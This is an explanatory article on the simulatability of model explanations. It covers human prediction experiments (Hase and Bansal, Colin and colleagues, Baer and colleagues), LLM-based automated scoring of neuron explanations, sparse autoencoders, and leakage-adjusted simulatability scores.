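# Automated scoring of neuron explanations and its roots in human simulatability experiments

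## Simulatability, neurons and features

Simulatability is how well an explanation of a machine-learning model lets a reader predict what the model will do. For example, a bank might use a model to approve or refuse loans, and an explanation of the model might consist of two rules: it refuses anyone with two or more missed payments in the past year, and it approves everyone else whose income is at least a third of the loan. A person who has studied these rules sees the file of a new applicant who earns well but has missed three payments in the past year, and predicts a refusal. Researchers then compare this prediction with the model's decision on the same file. They repeat this for a few dozen files to measure how often the person is right, and can compare the result with that of people who never saw the rules.

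Since 2023, researchers have run a similar test without people. The explanation describes a single neuron, a small unit inside a language model, and may be as short as "fires on legal terms". A second language model reads the explanation along with a passage of text and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces a version in which the predictions run from 0 to 10 and the score is their correlation with the neuron's real responses.

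The subject model is the model being explained. The reader is the person or model that makes the prediction, and a model that does this is called a simulator. The explainer is the person, method or model that produced the explanation.

### Early definitions

Under the strict standard in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. This standard does not involve explanations. It depends on the model's size rather than its type, so a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude.

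Simulatability in this sense is a property of the whole model. Lipton distinguished it from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Describing a language model neuron by neuron is closer to decomposability, yet the automated test checks these descriptions by prediction, a method that comes from simulatability.

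The prediction criterion comes from a different 2016 paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. Their method explains by example, picking typical cases from a dataset and cases that the typical ones fail to represent. They called a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", as quoted in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024). Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* spread a looser paraphrase, which makes interpretability a matter of degree and drops "efficiently".

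Scorzato thinks the definition of simulatability does not work outside its original setting, because it is unclear whether the user may have a tool. If tools are allowed, the user can run an identical copy of the network, so every network is perfectly interpretable. If they aren't, most of modern science fails the test, since hardly anyone can derive its predictions without instruments. Scorzato finds no such ambiguity in image recognition, where everyone takes human vision for granted as the tool. The problem matters for the work that came after 2023. When a language model is the reader, the tool does all of the predicting, and a score means little until one knows what the model can do unaided.

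Later work judged the explanation rather than the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation as useful insofar as it lets its reader predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs, which the reader has not studied beforehand. They credit the idea to Kim and colleagues. By this definition, a network with billions of parameters can be simulatable if someone finds a good enough explanation of it.

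### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

- **Application-grounded:** real users do real work. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and researchers measure whether they diagnose better. This is strong evidence, and expensive.
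- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task. Lay participants can replace experts, so studies are cheaper and larger, and experimenters can control things like time pressure.
- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part. Researchers measure a formal property that stands in for quality, for example how few inputs a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim place simulation at the human-grounded level and describe two forms of it. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and is asked what must change in the input to produce a different one. In their experiment with students, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the input themselves and asked what the model would do with the edited version, because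 predictions are easier to collect than creative answers. Counterfactual simulation now usually means their variant. In the loan case, a reader who knows why the model refused an applicant on £30,000 a year would predict its decision if the same applicant earned £40,000.

Some studies still use the original form. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 participants adjust one property of a wine or a mushroom until they thought the model would change its classification. Participants did worse at this than at forward simulation, which the study attributes to the need to reason backwards from the desired output.

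A test in which a language model reads the explanation is hard to place in this scheme, because it has the form of forward simulation but no human takes part, which makes it a proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that proxies are most appropriate once human experiments have validated them. On that view, a simulator's score depends on studies with people for its authority, and someone has to show that those studies support its use.

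### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron combines numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a neuron has a separate activation for every token. In the sentence "The plaintiff filed a motion on Tuesday", a neuron for legal terms might have high activations on "plaintiff" and "motion" and activations near zero elsewhere.

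*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes most neurons in current language models as polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things, perhaps legal terms, the names of rivers and closing brackets in code. Some neurons do have one clear meaning, and these may represent the network's most common or most important features.

The usual explanation for the mixture is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons are a list of $d$ numbers, which defines a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, a particular pattern across many neurons. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features in nearly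 perpendicular directions interfere slightly, so when one is active, others register faintly too, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nobody can identify the features by looking at one neuron at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It learns to rewrite the subject model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the $d$ activations at one token. The encoder, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes it, subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}$, multiplies the result by a learned matrix $E$ and adds a second offset $\mathbf{c}$:

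$$\mathbf{z} = \phi\big(E(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{c}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ holds $m$ feature activations and the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then uses another learned matrix, $D$, to rebuild an approximation of the original from the few that remain:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

Each column of $D$ is one direction, and the full set of $m$ features is the dictionary. Typically $m$ is much larger than $d$. In the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives, training minimises the average of

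$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The formula does not reward features for making sense to a person. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable things, such as specific words or grammatical structures, but this is an empirical finding that someone has to check for each feature.

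OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 paper that introduced the automated test, covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small model by present standards. If a person needed five minutes to read example texts for one neuron and write a description, describing them all would take 25,600 hours, or nearly thirteen years of full-time work. Feature dictionaries can contain millions of features, and at the same pace one million would take about forty years. Someone would still have to check whether the descriptions were any good.

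### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often mix the two up. They give the example of a system that learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating justifications people have written. Its output will read well, but nothing ties it to what the model computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Lipton had already warned of "misleading but plausible" explanations, and compared them to the way admissions offices cite "leadership" to cover for discrimination.

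Asking people whether an explanation looks right can therefore measure only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge its faithfulness, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

A prediction test gets around this because it checks readers' predictions against the subject model's actual outputs. Suppose the bank's model decides by postcode, but the explanation mentions only income. Readers may find the explanation convincing and give it top marks, but they will wrongly predict approval for a rich applicant from a postcode that the model refuses. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) defend their own test on the same grounds, arguing that liking an explanation does not make anyone better at predicting the model.

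The test also measures whether a reader can use the explanation. Colin and colleagues observe that a complete list of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader, so a low score can mean either that the explanation is false or that the reader could not use it. A false explanation can also score well. If nearly all the rich applicants live in postcodes that the model favours, the false explanation based on income predicts very well, and only the rare applicants who break the pattern can expose the error. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the link between prediction and faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The postcode case shows how easily this assumption fails on a limited set of inputs. A model's reasoning cannot be observed directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, as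 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, and different proxies can disagree.

With a single neuron, the claim is narrower and easier to check. "Fires on legal terms" describes when the neuron is active, which researchers can record exactly, but it gives no information about the neuron's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or keep count of sentences. The same description would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

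### The parts of a simulation test

Every test of this kind has the same six parts, whoever does the reading.

| Part | Loan model | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Two rules about payments and income | "Fires on legal terms" |
| Reader | A person | A language model, the simulator |
| Target: what the reader predicts | Approval or refusal | The activation on each token |
| Item: one case to predict | An applicant's file | A passage of text |
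| Control | The same files without the rules | The same passages without the description, or with one that belongs to another neuron |
| Score | Correct predictions, compared with the control | Correlation between predicted and true activations |

The control is the easiest part to leave out. A reader who has never seen the bank's rules can still guess that people with missed payments get refused, and the explanation deserves no credit for those answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, build the control into the score. Their subject models answered a question about a passage of text and explained the answer, and the reader, GPT-5-mini, had to predict how the same model would answer another question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without the explanation. The score is the difference in accuracy:

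$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{with}} - \text{Score}_{\text{without}}$$

When the subject model was Llama-3-8B, its own step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 24 percentage points, while an explanation that only named the most important word lowered them slightly. Hong and Roth then gave the reader Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of other models, and accuracy still rose by about 18 points on average. So most of the gain came from information about the passage and the questions, which would help predict any competent model. Comparing results with and without an explanation cannot separate this information from information specific to Llama.

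Colin and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps by dividing people's accuracy at predicting a model's decisions with the explanation by their accuracy without it, while Hong and Roth subtract the second from the first. If people predict 60% of the decisions unaided and 75% with an explanation, the ratio is 1.25 and the difference is 15 points. Colin and colleagues also showed a third group of participants heat maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but carried no information about the model. This controls for the possibility that people do better simply because they have something to look at.

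## How people were tested on predicting a model

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran an experiment to measure how much an explanation improves a person's ability to predict a model's behavior. Earlier studies had also asked people to simulate models, but their results didn't separate the effect of the explanations from other things that help a person guess right. Much of the later work with human subjects either copies Hase and Bansal's procedure or criticizes it.

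### The procedure

Students predicted the outputs of neural networks on two kinds of data. One network classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other worked on tabular data, where each case is a row of attributes such as a person's age, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test a student saw explanations from one of five methods:

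- LIME makes many small changes to an input, fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on these variants, and lists five words or attributes with their weights.
- Anchor looks for a rule, such as "the sentence contains *bittersweet*", under which the network almost always gives the same output.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips, and shows the steps.
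- Prototype uses a different network, which classifies each input by its closest match among a few dozen typical cases, and shows that match.
- Composite combines the other four.

The forward test had four phases:

1. The student studies 16 inputs, each with its true label and the network's output.
2. The student predicts the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
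3. The student returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The student predicts the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual test drops the learning phases. The student sees an original input, its true label and the network's output, and predicts the network's output on an edited version of the input. After doing this for every input, the student repeats the predictions, this time with an explanation of each original output. For example, the film network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A program then swapped some of the words for similar ones, which produced "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The network rated this as negative. The edited sentences were often ones that no reviewer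 would write, but Hase and Bansal kept them because the network has to classify odd inputs too.

### Leaks, lucky guesses and skipped questions

LIME's explanation includes the network's estimated probability for each class, so a student who saw it next to a test item could copy the answer. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a heat map that only encodes the predicted class, which would let people score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. To prevent copying, the forward test shows explanations only on the 16 learning examples. This makes the task much harder, since the student has to draw a general lesson from those examples and apply it to new cases. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stays in view, but it concerns an output the student already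 knows.

Another problem is that people can do these tasks themselves. The film network was right on about 81% of its test sentences, so a student who judged every sentence correctly and ignored the network would match its output about 81% of the time. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose items so that correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives were equally common, which would lower that student's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the network's output, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

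Students also had to make a prediction for every item. An Anchor rule about the word "bittersweet" may be very reliable for the few sentences that contain it, but it doesn't help predict the rest. If students could answer only where the rule applied, a very narrow explanation would look excellent.

### What the explanations changed

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten others a second time, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The table below gives students' average accuracy before they saw explanations (in per cent) and the change afterwards (in percentage points), with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

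| | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7 ± 7.1 | 70.7 ± 7.0 | 69.7 ± 6.2 | 63.1 ± 7.9 |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
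| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are clearly above zero: LIME on tabular data and Prototype in the counterfactual test. These two are weak evidence, because if no explanation had helped, chance alone would still put about one in twenty past this threshold. But the intervals are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points. Hase and Bansal ask for caution on the same grounds. The safest reading is that no method had a large effect across all conditions.

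Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained software agents to do the same task in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They restate the human results as forward simulation accuracies of 81.9% ± 8.8 with LIME, 75.8% ± 8.5 with Anchor and 70.7% ± 6.9 with no explanation. However, these figures match the original study's column for tabular data, which pools the forward and counterfactual tests. The margins given for LIME and Anchor apply to the changes from no explanation (11.3 and 5.0 points), not to the accuracies. In the forward test alone, with both types of data together, LIME took students from about 70% to about 75%, and the interval around that gain includes zero.

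Individual items suggest why the gains were small. In the "bittersweet" example, Anchor's whole explanation was that the sentence contained that word, so it gave the student no help once the word was removed. LIME listed five words with tiny weights, including the three that the program had changed, so a student would not have expected the output to flip. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after the explanations. LIME did better with a review that began "Pretty much sucks" and later mentioned a funny moment. It gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a small negative weight to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a similar word. With LIME or Prototype explanations, 5 of 6 responses correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, up from 3 of 6.

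### Ratings of the explanations

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both types of data, although Composite had no clear effect on accuracy in either. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly from it. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for tabular data was nearly the same. They point out that this does not prove that ratings and usefulness are unrelated. But anyone who wants to use ratings in place of a prediction test would need to show that the two are related.

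Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, reused the four-phase procedure with 241 people at their university. The model flagged online reviews that had nothing to do with the product, in this case chocolate bars. One group of participants got lists of words that are frequent in normal reviews, another got the most influential words according to SHAP (a method that, like LIME, assigns importance to parts of the input), and a third got explanations written by GPT-3. Accuracy changed by −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points respectively, with standard deviations of 13 to 14 points between participants. All participants later ranked the three kinds of explanation by usefulness. They put the frequent words first, narrowly ahead of GPT-3's explanations, although accuracy had fallen most in the group that got the frequent words. GPT-3's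 explanations ranked above SHAP's even though GPT-3 had no access to the model and was given only a description of the task and the model's verdict on each review.

In the study by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues, participants correctly predicted 70% to 76% of the model's outputs before they saw any explanation, because anyone can tell whether a review is about chocolate. The researchers repeatedly warned participants to simulate the model, but suspect that some used their own judgement anyway. They balanced normal and irrelevant reviews, but people can still score well using their own judgement if the model is usually right.

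Explanations did help people in a more recent test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. Participants had to predict the robot's next answer rather than give their own. Each of the 50 questions had seven follow-ups, each made by a different method. Participants predicted more accurately in the second phase, when they could also read GPT-4's own explanation of its first answer. Such an explanation can contain facts directly relevant to the follow-up, whereas a list of weighted words from a film review rarely does.

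### Before and after, or separate groups

Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement in the last phase must come from the explanations, since nothing else is new. Colin and colleagues disagree because practice alone may improve the answers. Every student first did the round without explanations, then spent more time on the same 16 examples and answered the same questions again. No group went through all four phases without explanations, so the effect of practice can't be measured. Fatigue could also have hidden a real benefit from the explanations. Colin and colleagues also object to showing the true labels, which serve no purpose in the task and may bias students towards them.

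The before-and-after design compares each person with themselves, which is an advantage when there are only 32 participants and some are much better at the task than others. Colin and colleagues instead put different people in each condition, which requires a far larger sample. They gathered data from 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three image tasks after screening. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. The training images came with the model's output and, in most groups, a heat map of the regions that had influenced it. The test images came without heat maps, but participants could look back at the training images from that round. The model was wrong on half the images in the two tasks where people might recognise the animal themselves.

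The heat maps helped most when the model was using a crude shortcut. In the first task, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People who trained without heat maps correctly predicted 63% of its outputs in the last round, while those who saw maps made by a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84%. Two of the other five methods also helped significantly. In the second task, the model distinguished two plant families by details of their leaves that non-experts don't know to look for. The gains were smaller, up to 13% over the accuracy of people without heat maps, and different methods did best. Simple saliency maps were among the most useful, though they had been among the least useful in the first task. The third task was to predict when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

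Colin and colleagues investigated why heat maps didn't help people in the fox task. The maps were no less faithful and no more complex than in the other two tasks, where they did help. Faithfulness was measured by how far the model's score falls when the marked regions are deleted, and in those two tasks some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. The fox task differed in that the marked regions looked much the same in both species. A heat map can show that the model relies on the ears, but a person also needs to know what about the ears matters. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three tasks.

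### Making explanations less correct

The finding about faithfulness is surprising, since one would expect a more accurate explanation to be more useful. But Grad-CAM maps and saliency maps also differ in blur and detail, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied accuracy on its own in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They preregistered the experiment, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data.

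Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants jagged curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers had generated the curves by adding either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to random ups and downs of a similar size, which made it hard to spot without help. A heat map marked where to look. For one group the marked region covered the peak or valley exactly, and for the others it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Participants did 20 training trials with feedback on each, then 20 test trials without feedback. The heat map stayed on screen during the test, but it showed only the location, so participants still had to see for themselves whether the curve had a peak or a valley there.

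| Overlap | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Difference from 100% overlap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% (23.7) | – |
| 85% | 62.5% (17.9) | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% (13.1) | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% (12.5) | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Guessing would give 50%. So correctness matters, but performance did not decline gradually. At 70% overlap people were already close to guessing, so their performance could not fall much further at 55%. The result for 85% is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no loss and a substantial one. This is unfortunate, as Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

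With perfect heat maps, some participants predicted nearly everything correctly while others stayed near chance, a split that the averages hide. Fewer participants succeeded with less accurate maps, and at 70% and 55% accuracy nobody got more than 15 of the 20 trials right. Because everyone in the experiment had a heat map, it can't show whether the poor maps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

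People's ratings were again a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect maps. Ratings of the explanations were somewhat related to participants' accuracy in the group with perfect maps, and almost unrelated in the others.

### Assumptions about the reader

The designers of these experiments expected readers to have limited attention and memory. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured what places demands on both in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suit certain aliens, and asked people to apply the rules to a case, to check a recommendation, or to decide whether a change in the case would make a difference. The rules contained everything needed to answer, so the experiment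 tested only whether people could use them. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

New concepts slowed people down the most. For example, a set of rules might define "gloomy" as "rainy and grumpy" and then refer to gloomy aliens. Each additional concept added about six seconds, and going from the fewest to the most added about twenty. Making the rules longer added at most about ten seconds, and repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written out each time than when they were replaced by a named concept. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer on harder rules. They would expect more errors under a time limit.

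Memory matters more when people can't look at the explanation while predicting. Some of Hase and Bansal's students reported trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. Rawshan and colleagues compared decision trees with lists of weights, and found that people could follow a tree while looking at it but predicted significantly worse when they had to recall it. They had also asked 24 students to think aloud. Some tried to estimate the weighted sum in their heads when given weights, and students followed a tree from one condition to the next. A low score in a forward test may therefore mean that the person forgot a good explanation or took a shortcut.

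Researchers tried to keep prior knowledge from influencing people's predictions. Lage and colleagues asked about aliens because nobody knows what they eat, and used a different alien for each question so that people would not generalise from one to the next. In their think-aloud study, Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". Baer and colleagues used abstract curves with unlabelled axes. When researchers used familiar subjects, such as films and foxes, they balanced the model's right and wrong answers so that people could not predict them from knowledge of the subject alone. All these precautions depend on the reader knowing roughly what an ordinary person knows, and on the researcher being able to guess what that is.

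Most of the forward tests also rely on participants being able to learn a rule from a few examples. After only five training images, the participants in Colin and colleagues' study who saw Grad-CAM heat maps correctly predicted 78% of the husky model's outputs, against 56% for those without heat maps. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the group with perfect maps was reliably above chance by the seventh training trial, but many of its members never learned the rule.

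The experiments treat correct prediction as a sign of understanding. Baer and colleagues checked this by asking participants afterwards what pattern the AI had used. In the group with perfect heat maps, 23 people had predicted at least 16 of the 20 test trials correctly, but only 12 of them correctly named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Some of these people may have understood more than they could express, since an abstract shape is hard to describe in a few words. Others may have learned to link a certain look under the heat map with an answer, without correctly understanding what the AI was doing.

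## Putting a model in the reader's place

Experiments with people can compare only a few kinds of explanation at a time, and they often end without a clear result. From 2020 on, researchers gave the same task to models, which can use thousands of examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had 16. The reader still had to predict the subject model's decisions, such as whether it would classify a film review as positive. The first model readers were networks trained on the subject model's past decisions, and later ones were general language models given only a prompt. Some researchers took the score as an estimate of how much an explanation would help a person, while others took it as a measure of the information the explanation contains.

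### Leaking explanations

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied explanations written in ordinary sentences. The models being explained answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life, or decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a reason for each answer. Earlier work had mostly scored such reasons by how closely their wording matched reasons people had written. This favours the wrong explanation whenever the model makes a mistake. If the correct answer is A and the model picks B, a reason for A will look more like the human text, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B.

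The simulator was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, and the subject models were of the same type. The simulator received a question and an explanation, and learned to predict the subject model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The researchers removed the question from some training examples and the explanation from others, so that the simulator also learned to predict from either one alone. Without this step, it relied too much on the explanations and did poorly with only the question, which would have made explanations look more helpful than they were.

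An explanation in words often gives the answer away. One question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard: passing out, death or exhaustion. The subject model chose exhaustion, and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". The simulator could predict the answer from this sentence without the question. Hase and colleagues call this leaking, and their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), handles leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right when it has both the question and the explanation, $b_i$ be 1 if it is right with the question alone, and $k_i$ be 1 if it is right with the explanation alone. All three are 0 otherwise. Then

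$$\mathrm{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \mathrm{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking items. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, of which 80 leak:

| | Items | Right with question and explanation | Right with question alone | Difference |
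|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 76 (95%) | 60 (75%) | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 9 (45%) | 11 (55%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 85 (85%) | 71 (71%) | +14 points |

Overall accuracy rises by 14 points, but LAS is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points. LAS gives the 20 explanations that don't leak the same total weight as the 80 that do, and the simulator's accuracy falls by 10 points on those 20.

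The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the everyday questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. But the model's LAS was −1.3, while the people's was 14.7. The best model, which wrote a separate explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3. Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking a fault in itself, since they estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leak, as do 97% of those for the sentence pairs.

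Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubt that averaging over two groups solves the problem. In the example above, explanations that named the answer would lift the leaking group from 75% to 100%, and the whole gain would count toward their score. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because one group is empty. If all but one leak, the one that doesn't can raise or lower the score by 50 points.

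The simulator was meant as a proxy for a human observer. To check this, three of the researchers did the same task on 600 items, though unlike the simulator they had not first studied the subject model's answers. Their results matched the simulator's fairly well on which explanations leak (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on which ones help (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, 50 helped the person, 104 made no difference and 5 misled them. In one question, John finds his old water hose near his car, and the task is to predict the model's answer about where he found it. An explanation that mentioned the garage corrected the simulator's prediction but made no difference to the person, who presumably thought of a garage as soon as they read "car".

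The score also depends on which model acts as the simulator. The human explanations for the sentence pairs scored 4.3 with T5-Base and −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. So LAS measures how much an explanation helps one trained simulator, and the evidence that this carries over to people is modest.

### Explanations as teaching material

Pruthi and colleagues prevent leaks by withholding explanations during the test, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. They compare the set-up to university admissions, where applicants study a committee's past decisions and the reasons for them to predict future ones. In their main experiment, the committee is a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Various methods mark the 10% of words in each review that mattered most to its decision. A second network, the student, trains on the reviews, decisions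 and marks, then predicts decisions on new reviews without marks. The score is its accuracy compared with that of a student trained without marks.

A network has no built-in way to use marked words, so the researchers had to choose one for the student. In one version, they penalised the student when its attention (the weight it gives to each word) differed from the marks. In the other, they trained the student to predict the marks as well as the decision. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a student trained in the first way.

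| Marked words | After 1,000 reviews | After 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Position code | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Subject model's attention | 93.9 | 95.2 |

The position code is designed to give away the answer to anyone who sees the marks during the test. It marks the first tenth of the review if the decision was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Here it only hurt the student's performance. Integrated gradients, which adds up each word's influence as the input changes gradually from a blank to the full review, helped a little. Marking the words that received most of the subject model's attention helped most.

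A simpler student that learned to predict the marks gained more, from 71.1% without marks to 78.1% with the attention marks after 4,000 reviews. It also reached 75.8% with random words marked and 77.4% with the position code. These two gains were not statistically significant, but they suggest that some of the improvement came from the extra training task, regardless of what was marked. Random marks are therefore a better control than no marks. Across all pairs of set-ups, which varied the student and how it used the marks, the rankings of the methods correlated at 0.52 on average.

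Pruthi and colleagues then gave a similar test to 30 people in three groups. Each person saw 40 reviews with marked words and the model's decisions, then predicted its decisions on 20 more. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance, but people showed no sign of the advantage that attention gave the networks. The researchers intend their score to measure an explanation's value to a student, which may be a person or a network. They warn that other explanations might score higher with a different student, and recommend checking results with the intended users where possible.

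In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) use a trained network's score to approximate how useful explanations are to people. They cite Pruthi and colleagues as having shown that a network can substitute for human understanding, but the experiment with 30 people does not support that claim. They also provide the explanations during the test, arguing that highlighting parts of the input adds no information. The position code is a counterexample because it highlights only words from the review and still reveals the decision.

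### Rehearsing a user study

Chen and colleagues wanted to find out which explanations are worth testing on people before running a study. Their agent is a small neural network that receives, as numbers, the same information a participant would see, such as a person's age and education with LIME's weight for each. It is trained on sample questions with the correct answers and scored on its accuracy on new ones. The questions depend on the study. They built agents for forward simulation, for judging whether raising one attribute would raise a model's output, and for judging whether a model's training data contained a certain flaw.

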